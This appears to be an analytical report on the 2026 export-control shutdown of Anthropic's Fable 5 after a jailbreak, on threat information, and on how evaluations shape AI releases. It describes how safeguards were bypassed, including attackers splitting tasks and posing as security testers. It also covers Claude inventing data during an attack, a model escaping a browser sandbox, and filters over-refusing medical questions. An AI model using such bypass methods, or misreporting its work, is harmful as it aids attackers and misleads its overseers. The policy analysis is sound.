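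Within two days, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to give code-repair help that its safeguards were set to refuse. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and its main cloud provider, told Anthropic promptly. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak the same day but stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, not only Anthropic's.

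Other accounts suggest the warning was less accidental. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable 5. At 1 p.m. Washington time, according to Axios's source at the company, they gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It applied export controls that required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone by about 10 p.m.

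The government wanted this outcome. In *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Axios cites a US official who said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising the order would effectively take the models offline. According to the official, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, but by June 16 the talks had stalled. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre for AI models, and the National Security Agency (NSA) judged the company's first changes inadequate, the official said. On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. In the letter, seen by Reuters (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman), Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence if circumstances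 changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

### What the Amazon report contained

Amazon has not published the report. The most detailed account comes from Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to review it. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with published flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review this code for security problems but helped repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs.

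Moussouris calls this ordinary defensive work. Kahn (2026), in *'Fix this code'*, adds that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same help to locate weaknesses.

Anthropic's description on June 12 mentioned only a small number of minor flaws that were already known. On June 30 it added that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, told Axios (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*) that this ability to write a "proof of concept" appeared to be what alarmed the White House. A script can test a repair by trying to trigger the original flaw, so Moussouris and the officials may have been describing the same output in different terms.

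The report didn't test the abilities that had made Mythos Preview alarming in April. According to Stamos, only the Mythos models could turn demonstrations like those in the report into complete attacks without human help, and Fable 5 could not search a codebase as large as the Linux kernel for every flaw. It is much easier to spot a known or planted flaw in code that someone has already selected.

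### What weaker models could do

After the shutdown, Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws as Fable 5. Anthropic tried eight models on the exploit demonstration, and all of them could reproduce it, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. The decision rule from the first section counts only marginal harm in H, so H was close to zero for this bypass. The benefit lost, B, was large. Anthropic said it was recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and the Glasswing partners lost a tool for fixing their software.

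However, the results come from Anthropic, which stood to gain most from them because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and its best product was offline. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison because Amazon's report is secret.

Anthropic also chose the outside reviewer, Moussouris, who told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She serves on a Commerce Department advisory committee and knows the subject well, but she had spent years negotiating exemptions from export controls for defensive security work, so she was likely to dislike this order whatever the report contained.

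Stamos organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. It had more than 40 signatures by June 14 and nearly 150 two days later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories, who included security executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, wrote that GPT‑5.5, older Claude models and Kimi could do the same kind of work, and that the Mythos-class models were good at it but "not uniquely good". Their testimony is useful because they use such models every day. But Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, so the others could vouch for what the models generally do but not for how they performed on Amazon's tasks.

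Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and it covers only the safeguards. Anthropic doesn't claim that CAISI confirmed the comparison with weaker models. CAISI could hold this view and still have rejected the first changes, because strong safeguards can have one known gap.

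Later testing by outsiders also favours Anthropic. In August the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that Fable 5 and GPT‑5.6 Sol had resisted every jailbreak its researchers tried, while many universal jailbreaks had worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. But Anthropic had added a new filter by then, so the result can't prove how well Fable 5 would have done in June.

### The government's case

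David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's account on June 13. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had bypassed the guardrails separating the consumer model from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" imposed the controls only after Amodei refused. He added that it wanted to lift them once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak.

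Sacks also accused Anthropic of inconsistency. The company had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon that needed regulation, so he found it "difficult to fathom" how a jailbreak of such a weapon could not be serious, New Kerala (2026) reported.

Both sides agree that Anthropic declined to take the model down voluntarily. It is less clear whether the company refused to fix the problem. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow, and Moussouris thought nobody could close it without making the model worse at defence, but Anthropic trained a filter against it within weeks. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that "this would have never happened" if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

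The government had a reasonable ground for concern, which the comparison with weaker models doesn't address. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, and only the safeguards keep the public from using its strongest abilities. Someone who found one gap in the safeguards within two days might soon find a bigger one.

The more often testers find narrow jailbreaks in well-protected models, the less finding one should raise concern about a serious hidden weakness. Anthropic had warned at the launch that narrow jailbreaks were likely, and many security experts think every current model has some. Suppose officials put the probability of a serious hidden weakness at 10%, and that testers would find a narrow jailbreak in every model with such a weakness and in 80% of other models. By Bayes' rule, finding one raises the probability to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80), or about 12%. The Amazon report was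 worth following up, but it was weak evidence that the whole system of safeguards was failing.

The White House asked the NSA to check Amazon's findings, and the agency concluded before the order that users could remove the guardrails, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. As eWeek describes it, the check did not establish how much an attacker would gain from doing so. A US official also told Axios that the government had run its own tests. The government has not published them, and Anthropic said that as of June 12 it had received only verbal evidence.

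An administration official told Axios that the order covered only Anthropic's models because no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set. The official was comparing the underlying models without their safeguards. The Amazon report concerned what a member of the public could get from Fable 5, so the relevant comparison was with the output of GPT‑5.5 or Kimi K2.7.

Security officials also worried about who could use Mythos. Herrera and Nolan summarise a Washington Post report that Anthropic had shown the government a list of 111 organisations due to receive access. The government approved the list, and Anthropic later disclosed about 50 more organisations, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic cut the company off quickly when asked, and the company named in news reports denies having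 ties to China. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* notes that the Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, is Amazon's executive chairman.

Semafor also reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos or already used the jailbreak. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said officials never raised the matter in their talks about Fable 5. The fear of unauthorised access had some basis, since outsiders had got into the restricted Mythos model in April using information from a data breach.

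These concerns are a better argument for controlling Mythos more tightly than for withdrawing Fable 5. A leak from a Glasswing partner would give an attacker Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, and withdrawing Fable 5 would not prevent such a leak.

### The cost of the new filter

Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the model may give information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The figure doesn't show how well the filter blocks other techniques.

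The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic admitted this when it announced the change but gave no figure. Even a low error rate can affect many people because almost all requests are harmless. In a hypothetical million coding requests with 100 from attackers, a filter that caught 99 of those and wrongly blocked 1% of the rest would stop about 10,000 harmless requests, roughly a hundred for every malicious one.

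Fable 5 passes the requests its filter blocks to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws and reproduced the exploit in Anthropic's comparison. If that comparison is right, the filter does little to stop an attacker, because Opus 4.8 may give the same help. The filter might still make a more serious bypass harder to achieve, but a defender with a harder problem is worse off with the weaker model.

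In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complains that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, so the filter hurts those that most need help. She also expects other American developers to make their filters oversensitive to avoid similar treatment. She doesn't measure either effect, but oversensitive filters would be a rational response to an order that punished a developer for a narrow gap.

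There is some evidence, although it comes from medicine, that Fable 5's filters interfere with specialists' work more than Anthropic's averages suggest. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that the model refused ordinary medical exam questions and standard descriptions of inherited metabolic diseases at rates well above the under 5% of sessions that Anthropic had reported. A session average across all users isn't directly comparable with refusals on a medical test, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the biology filter was responsible. But the average could be low even if one profession met refusals often.

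### An error of evidence, of politics, or both?

Several facts suggest politics played a part. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose. The administration responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk", which barred its models from military work. Sacks had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to win favourable regulation. An unnamed source told Axios that officials saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", and Kahn reports a suggestion that Anthropic may have inflamed the dispute by choosing her. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who supports some controls on frontier models, questioned the administration's motives in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

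Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes. The warning came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and so had a strong financial reason not to harm it, though the two companies also compete. The government restored access in under three weeks, which would be odd if it had mainly wanted to damage the company.

The procedure was poor whatever the motive. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not required to, according to S&P Global (2026). Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic no details of the security concern, so the company could not tell what evidence would satisfy the government.

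It is easier to show that officials misread the evidence than that they acted out of political hostility. They had grounds to believe that the bypass worked, but they treated this as proof that it was dangerous. Hostility may explain why they dismissed Anthropic's claim that other models could do the same, but they may also have simply distrusted a company defending its product. Anthropic had also spent two months telling them how dangerous Mythos was.

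They could have checked the claim, which Anthropic made during Friday's calls, before sending the letter. The NSA or CAISI could have given Amazon's code and prompts to Opus 4.8, GPT‑5.5 and Kimi K2.7, which were all available by then. Amazon's researchers had even included an Opus model in their tests, according to Moussouris, so their report may have contained part of the answer. The check would probably have taken hours, or a day or two with the manual steps. If Anthropic had agreed to a pause of that length, it would have been much less disruptive than nearly three weeks offline.

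If the weaker models had failed, the government would have had a strong case for keeping Fable 5 offline until Anthropic fixed the gap. If they had succeeded, as Anthropic says they did, officials could have left the model on sale and asked for a fix. Anthropic, Amazon and others have since begun drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks that includes a comparison with weaker models. The check would not have resolved the questions about Mythos's users, but the government could have dealt with those by restricting Mythos 5 alone.

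## What is missing or slanted in the threat information developers receive?

Anthropic and the government argued over what Fable 5 could do, but a model's abilities are only part of a threat. The danger also depends on what attackers want, what they can already do and how well their targets are protected. FAS's *Converging Risks* (2026), a report by the Federation of American Scientists, uses a formula that is common in national security:

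risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

In the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, threat covers the actors, their intentions and their capabilities. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence covers the harm that follows. Because the formula multiplies these factors, a large gain in capability adds little risk if nobody wants to cause the harm.

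A user's intent is hard to judge from a conversation with a model. *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* (Combs, 2026) reports that one user asked Claude for help with a grant application to study chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain for weeks or months. An honest virologist might ask for the same help, but Anthropic was suspicious, partly because of the institution behind the application, which it did not name. The company said it was banning the accounts it linked to this activity. Outsiders can't tell whether it stopped misuse that no capability evaluation could have revealed or cut off useful research.

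### Who sees what

No organisation has all the information that a release decision needs.

| Who | What they can see | What they mostly can't see |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Requests to their own models and the accounts that send them | Use of rivals' models; what an attacker does elsewhere |
| Governments | Classified intelligence on hostile groups; secret tests; reports from victims | Most private use of AI models; attacks that nobody reports |
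| Security companies | Break-ins at their customers and the tools attackers leave behind | Often, whether the attacker used AI and which model |
| Publishers of downloadable models | How many people download them | What people do with them on their own machines |

The last row shows the largest gap. Britain's NCSC has observed Russian hackers adapting and retraining open models for intelligence work, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. No developer's monitoring would detect this, and an intelligence agency will see only some of it.

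*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, says that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a few companies, which lack both knowledge of national security and a commercial reason to manage risks to it. The companies voluntarily share some information with the US government, but Egan and colleagues expect this to become less adequate as the companies have more to lose by being open.

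A developer that finds little misuse of its model can't conclude that few people want to misuse it. Those who do may be using another model, or the developer may have failed to catch them. Account holders may also be using false identities. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, said in June 2026 that hackers were buying American identities to get access to restricted models, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*.

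### Anthropic's report on AI-run espionage

The best-known threat report from a developer is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025 the company noticed a group using Claude to break into organisations, and it believes the group worked for the Chinese state. The attackers told the model they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own.

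The group went after roughly 30 targets, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and called the operation the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale".

Many security specialists were unimpressed by Anthropic's report. Researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that defenders use to check whether the same attacker has attacked them too. A consultant quoted by The Stack called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared the indicators privately with firms and research groups, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton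 of human work*.

That answers part of the complaint, since the organisations most able to use the indicators may have had them. It doesn't answer the objection from Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, who praised Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wrote that outsiders couldn't tell which tasks AI had sped up and which the attackers could have done with standard tools. Anthropic itself said the group relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source hacking tools. Without a comparison between the AI and standard tools, readers can't estimate how much the AI helped the attackers, and so can't say how much harm a stricter release would have prevented.

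Klein's own account also makes the attack sound less autonomous. He told CyberScoop that people had built the software that directed Claude, that this was the hardest part, and that a person reviewed the results before the attack moved on. In one of the report's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Those times apparently leave out the work of building the system. Klein still considered the case serious because he thought the campaign would otherwise have needed a team of about ten people.

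The attribution to China is harder to assess. Klein cited the choice of targets and overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, and said he couldn't reveal everything. SC Media pointed out that the report didn't explain its method and that no government agency had publicly confirmed the conclusion. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would choose an American model whose owner was likely to catch it. She suggested that the group may have wanted the US government to notice.

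Anthropic disclosed in its report that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data, for instance by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. One researcher, quoted by Digitpatrox, dismissed the whole report as "marketing guff", but a company that only wanted to advertise its model's power would probably have left these failures out.

### What is known about misuse in 2026

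Anthropic has since published figures on many more users. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score based on the user's intent and skill, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible damage. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

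These accounts are a subset of those Anthropic banned, chosen because Anthropic knew enough about what they had done. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. If Anthropic had become about two and a half times as likely to catch and document the riskier accounts, relative to the others, their share would have risen from 33% to about 56% even if the attackers had not changed. Guru and colleagues also saw more users asking for help inside networks they had already entered, which suggests some of the rise was real.

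They found that users' technical skill was a poor guide to danger. Its correlation with the rest of the risk score was only 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match. Claude graded the users' skill from their prompts, so the grades may be rough. But if the finding is right, developers can't protect the public just by watching for experts.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes individual cases. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and used AI to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. Criminals associated with the ShinyHunters group stole more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

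This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise, so other defenders can look for the same attackers. One part of the Russian case also has outside support, because Microsoft had already described in July how the group used hotel Wi‑Fi to steal data and deliver malware.

Anthropic says these cases are the most notable and aren't typical, so they show what some attackers have done but not how often it happens. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models, apart from one case of distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers to train another model. This might mean that the restrictions and filters worked, that older models were good enough for the attackers, or that Anthropic missed some misuse. Each explanation would justify a different decision about the next release.

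Agencies that deal with victims get different information. On November 24 the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, attackers used security-testing software to find and exploit weaknesses automatically. They combined it with cheap open models or bought access to other models from illicit resellers. Some organisations suffered break-ins or lost services.

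The AI-driven attacks used common tools against old weaknesses, but they had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* lists guessable passwords among the weaknesses and says the rise coincided with the appearance of free autonomous hacking tools such as Artex and Cairn.

The NCSC's annual figures don't measure this rise because they cover the year to August 31, which ended just before it began. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that the agency received 1,831 reports of attacks that year, gave support in 337 cases and classed 80 of those as nationally significant. In the same review, the agency judged that AI was more likely to scale up existing methods than to find new flaws, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*.

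Some of Anthropic's evidence points the other way. Its September report describes Chinese-speaking hackers, some of them undergraduates, who had Claude search for flaws around the clock. The search produced more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. The two accounts are compatible, because Anthropic saw people looking for new flaws while the NCSC saw the attacks that reached British organisations. A flaw found in the summer may not be used in an attack until much later, if at all.

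The NCSC's finding matters for release decisions because withholding the newest model would do little to stop attacks that rely on open models and weak passwords. Better account checks might do more, at least against the resellers. But the finding doesn't show that a Mythos-class model would be safe to release without safeguards, since it describes what attackers do with the models they can already get.

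### How a test turned into a break-in

On June 11, 2026, the day before the government's order against Fable 5, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He said his source was General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. The public therefore first heard the claim second-hand, without any details of the test.

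The Economist repeated the quotation on June 14. According to Tom's Hardware, it spread on social media about a week later, where people claimed the model had "hacked the NSA". On June 21 the journalist who wrote the Economist article called that version false and explained that the model had been used alongside other tools in an authorised test.

By then the press was making stronger claims. IBTimes UK's headline said that Mythos had "cracked" the systems, although its article added that no agency had confirmed this. In Russia, Rambler's *Нейросеть Mythos взломала почти все секретные системы АНБ* said the model had got into secret databases that would take decades to break into by ordinary methods, whereas Warner had compared hours with weeks.

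An unnamed US official gave the news agency AP a narrower account. In a test with the intelligence agencies, Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. The difference between finding and exploiting a flaw had already caused confusion about Mythos in April. It matters here because finding these flaws would be a useful security check, while exploiting them would be a national emergency.

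The official's version is more precise, but nobody has confirmed it either. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment to AP, and an official has an obvious reason to reassure people that classified systems are safe. The statement also does not rule out that the model exploited the flaws later. The Next Web (2026) notes that the dispute is about what this particular test showed, not the model's general skill at attacks.

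To use the result in a release decision, a developer would need to know what access the model had at the start, how many systems the testers tried, and what human experts with older tools would have found in the same time. None of this is public, so a developer can't tell how many systems "almost all" covers or whether "hours" is faster than a skilled team would have been.

### What secrecy withholds

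CAISI was the US government body best placed to publish a neutral account of such results. In June 2026, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration carried out a new executive order on testing. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal article, says CAISI continued to evaluate models internally. As a civilian agency, it had been able to share its findings with other researchers, and analysts doubted security agencies would do the same.

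The instruction came within days of the dispute over Fable 5. If CAISI had been free to publish a comparison of Fable 5 with the weaker models, the public wouldn't have had to choose between Anthropic's word and the government's.

The executive order led to a voluntary framework under which the government reviews the most advanced models before release. The White House announced in early August that it had finished the framework, but didn't publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four agencies on September 1 to find out what the framework says, which companies take part and what legal authority the government has for it. The group argues that officials who have already retaliated against an AI company could use secret rules to favour some companies over others, but Allen doesn't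 give an example of a biased review.

The government's explanation seems to have changed. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that a White House spokesperson said in September that even unclassified material need not be "broadcast" to everyone. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale* reported at the time that the framework was not classified, but that the benchmark for deciding which models count as frontier was classified.

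On October 30, however, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, citing national security among its grounds for withholding the framework. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the records include the seven-page framework and 28 messages to AI companies about partners cleared for early access. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

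Keeping some of this secret makes sense because developers who know exactly which tasks a test contains can train their models to do well on those tasks and neglect everything else. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, prove in a mathematical model that a fixed, published set of tasks can't reliably prevent this, and that choosing tasks at random can reduce the problem. But in their model the evaluator still publishes the scoring rule and the method of choosing tasks. Their argument therefore supports hiding the federal framework's test questions, but not its rules for who gets tested and what happens afterwards.

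### Who gains from alarm, and who from reassurance

In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay written when OpenAI's o1 was a current model, the policy analyst Anton Leicht explains why alarming results can benefit almost everyone who produces them. A developer gains because a dangerous ability is also an impressive one. Journalists and evaluators get attention, and a model that misbehaves in 1% of trials makes almost as good a headline as one that misbehaves in 50%. Leicht also points out that some funders support both evaluation organisations and the policy groups that want to make evaluations compulsory.

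Reassuring results have their own beneficiaries.

| Party | Possible gain from alarm | Possible gain from reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Publicity; rules that burden smaller rivals more | Sales, an earlier release, calmer investors |
| Its rivals | Restrictions on a competitor's model | Lighter rules for the whole industry |
| Evaluators | Attention, funding, demand for more tests | Good relations with the companies that grant access |
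| Security vendors | Customers who want protection from AI | Confidence in the products they already sell |
| Government offices | A larger role and budget | Credit for keeping systems safe; faster growth |

The argument over CAISI involves several of these interests. Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, wanted the agency to keep its power. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and White House adviser, warned that overzealous testing would slow releases. Each position suits the person or company that holds it, but this doesn't show that anyone misstated a finding.

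A claim should change people's minds less when whoever makes it has a motive to do so. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new threat is serious. If a company would publish an alarming report in 90% of the cases where the threat is serious and in 10% of those where it isn't, the report raises the probability to about 79%. If publicity is so valuable that the company would publish in 60% of the harmless cases, the same report raises the probability only to about 39%, even if everything in it is true.

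Evidence that an organisation has slanted its threat information has to come from something other than its motive, such as a gap between its claims and its own data, or an unfavourable result that it withheld. Darktrace (2026), a security company, published a survey in which nearly half of security professionals lacked confidence in their ability to stop AI-powered attacks, a result that helps it sell its products. But it also published its finding that the share who felt unprepared fell from 60% in 2024 to 45% in 2025. There is no sign in these figures that Darktrace slanted its reporting to help sales.

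Anthropic's espionage report comes closer to being slanted, because its claims about autonomy sounded stronger than Klein's description of the work people had done. The report did mention the human operators and Claude's errors, so the problem was emphasis, not false data. Anthropic's finding that nobody had misused Fable or Mythos for hacking is reassuring but deserves similar caution, because the company sells access to Fable and outsiders can't check its logs.

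Leicht worries most about the effect of alarming results that pile up without consequences. Someone who already fears AI will take a test result as proof of danger, while a sceptic will reply that the testers told the model to misbehave. If the company then releases the model and nothing visibly goes wrong, the sceptic has a reason to ignore the next warning, even if it is correct. Leicht therefore wants evaluators, or someone who combines their results, to say whether a finding concerns the current model or only the direction of progress, and to recommend how the developer should respond.

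## Do evaluations drive release decisions, and which decisions look wrong in hindsight?

An evaluation drives a release decision if a different result would have led the developer to decide differently. Outsiders can rarely check this, because a company that has already made up its mind can still run tests and publish the scores. The most useful cases are those where a company changed its plan after seeing a result.

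OpenAI's handling of GPT‑6 Astra is the best-documented case. After early results in August 2026 raised the possibility of Critical cyber ability, experts tested the model against a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI reports that Astra built a complete browser attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, strengthened the safeguards and planned to limit the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers at first.

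OpenAI still released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after its first public warning. The evaluation results changed the date and conditions of the release, but not whether it happened. Part of the delay came from an accident rather than an evaluation result, because OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face.

People who doubt that evaluations drive release decisions can point to a commitment Anthropic dropped. In 2023 the company committed to defining the thresholds and warning signs for its next safety level, ASL-4, before training a model that needed ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025 without having published the detailed warning signs. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had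 changed how the levels worked. It gave Opus 4 stronger safeguards than its policy clearly required, so this was not a case of ignoring a test result. But a developer that is free to rewrite its policy can change what a test result requires it to do.

Google offered Gemini 2.5 Flash in preview even though it had done worse than its predecessor on two safety tests. Liberal.gr's *Το νέο μοντέλο AI της Google εμφανίζει χαμηλότερες επιδόσεις στην ασφάλεια* reports that it scored 4.1% worse on text prompts and 9.6% worse on image prompts. Google blamed false positives for part of the decline. The tests measured how often the model broke ordinary content rules, so Google may reasonably have accepted slightly lower safety scores for a model that followed instructions better.

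In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that the major companies all test their models before release but doubts that the tests have "teeth". The record since 2025 supports a milder version of this doubt. Test results have changed release dates, who could use the models and which filters were applied, but in none of the cases below did a developer permanently give up a capability.

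### From "it can't" to "our safeguards will stop it"

A developer can argue that a release is safe because the model lacks a dangerous ability, or because safeguards will stop people from misusing it. Until the spring of 2025, the leading companies relied on the lack of dangerous abilities. By the end of that summer, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all relied on safeguards to address the risk of biological weapons.

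Anthropic was the first to strengthen its safeguards, with Opus 4. In June 2025 OpenAI set out new safeguards because its models were approaching the High threshold for biology. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (August 2025) acknowledged that the model's biology abilities "significantly exceed human expert baselines" and described added protections. For hacking, it still used the older argument that the model was not capable enough, citing outside testers who had found Grok 4 less able than a human professional to carry out a whole attack.

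Under the older argument, a high score could stop a release. Now it mostly determines which safeguards the model needs. A false alarm in a capability test therefore leads the developer to block some user requests, when it might once have kept the model from being released. A mistake about the safeguards has become more serious, because the developer may be releasing a model with an ability it believes to be dangerous.

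The developer has to believe both that its filters will withstand jailbreaks and that nobody will steal the model's weights. Outsiders can test the filters by attacking the product, but they have no comparable way to test whether the weights are secure.

Even the first belief is hard to assess from published figures. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. If an attacker could rephrase a request ten times, and each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the probability of getting past Astra's refusals at least once would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also has filters and account monitoring behind the refusals. Outsiders would learn more from the failure rate of all the layers together.

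### Five decisions to hold a model back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT‑2, a model that could continue any text a user gave it. OpenAI published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Its evidence was mostly the fluency of the model's writing, which did not show how much the model would help a propagandist who could already hire writers. OpenAI published larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

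By then two graduates of Brown University had published their own copy of the full-size model, which anyone could download from August without OpenAI's limits. No visible flood of machine-written propaganda followed. OpenAI seems to have overestimated the danger of this model. The decision to wait is easier to defend, because it delayed a research model by nine months and gave OpenAI time to look for misuse before an irreversible release.

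The US government prompted the delay of GPT‑5.6. On June 26, 2026, two weeks after the order against Fable 5, OpenAI gave the model to a small group of partners and shared the partners' names with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says the company limited the release at the government's request. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (Kundu, 2026) reports that two White House offices had raised concerns and that officials worried about attacks on critical infrastructure. The administration was to approve customers case by case. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called extensive testing "not a bad idea" but objected to the government picking the customers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*.

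OpenAI's evidence was mixed. Telegraph India's *Sol searching* reports that Sol, the strongest version, performed about as well as Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using a third of the tokens. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found flaws and the building blocks of an attack but didn't assemble a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI rated Sol below Critical.

The Commerce Department approved the public launch after CAISI ran additional tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government*. Moon (2026) gives the launch date as July 9 in *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*, so the delay lasted 13 days. The government hasn't published what CAISI found, and outsiders can't tell whether the tests could have changed the decision. But a delay this short needs much less evidence to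 justify it than an indefinite one, because little benefit is lost.

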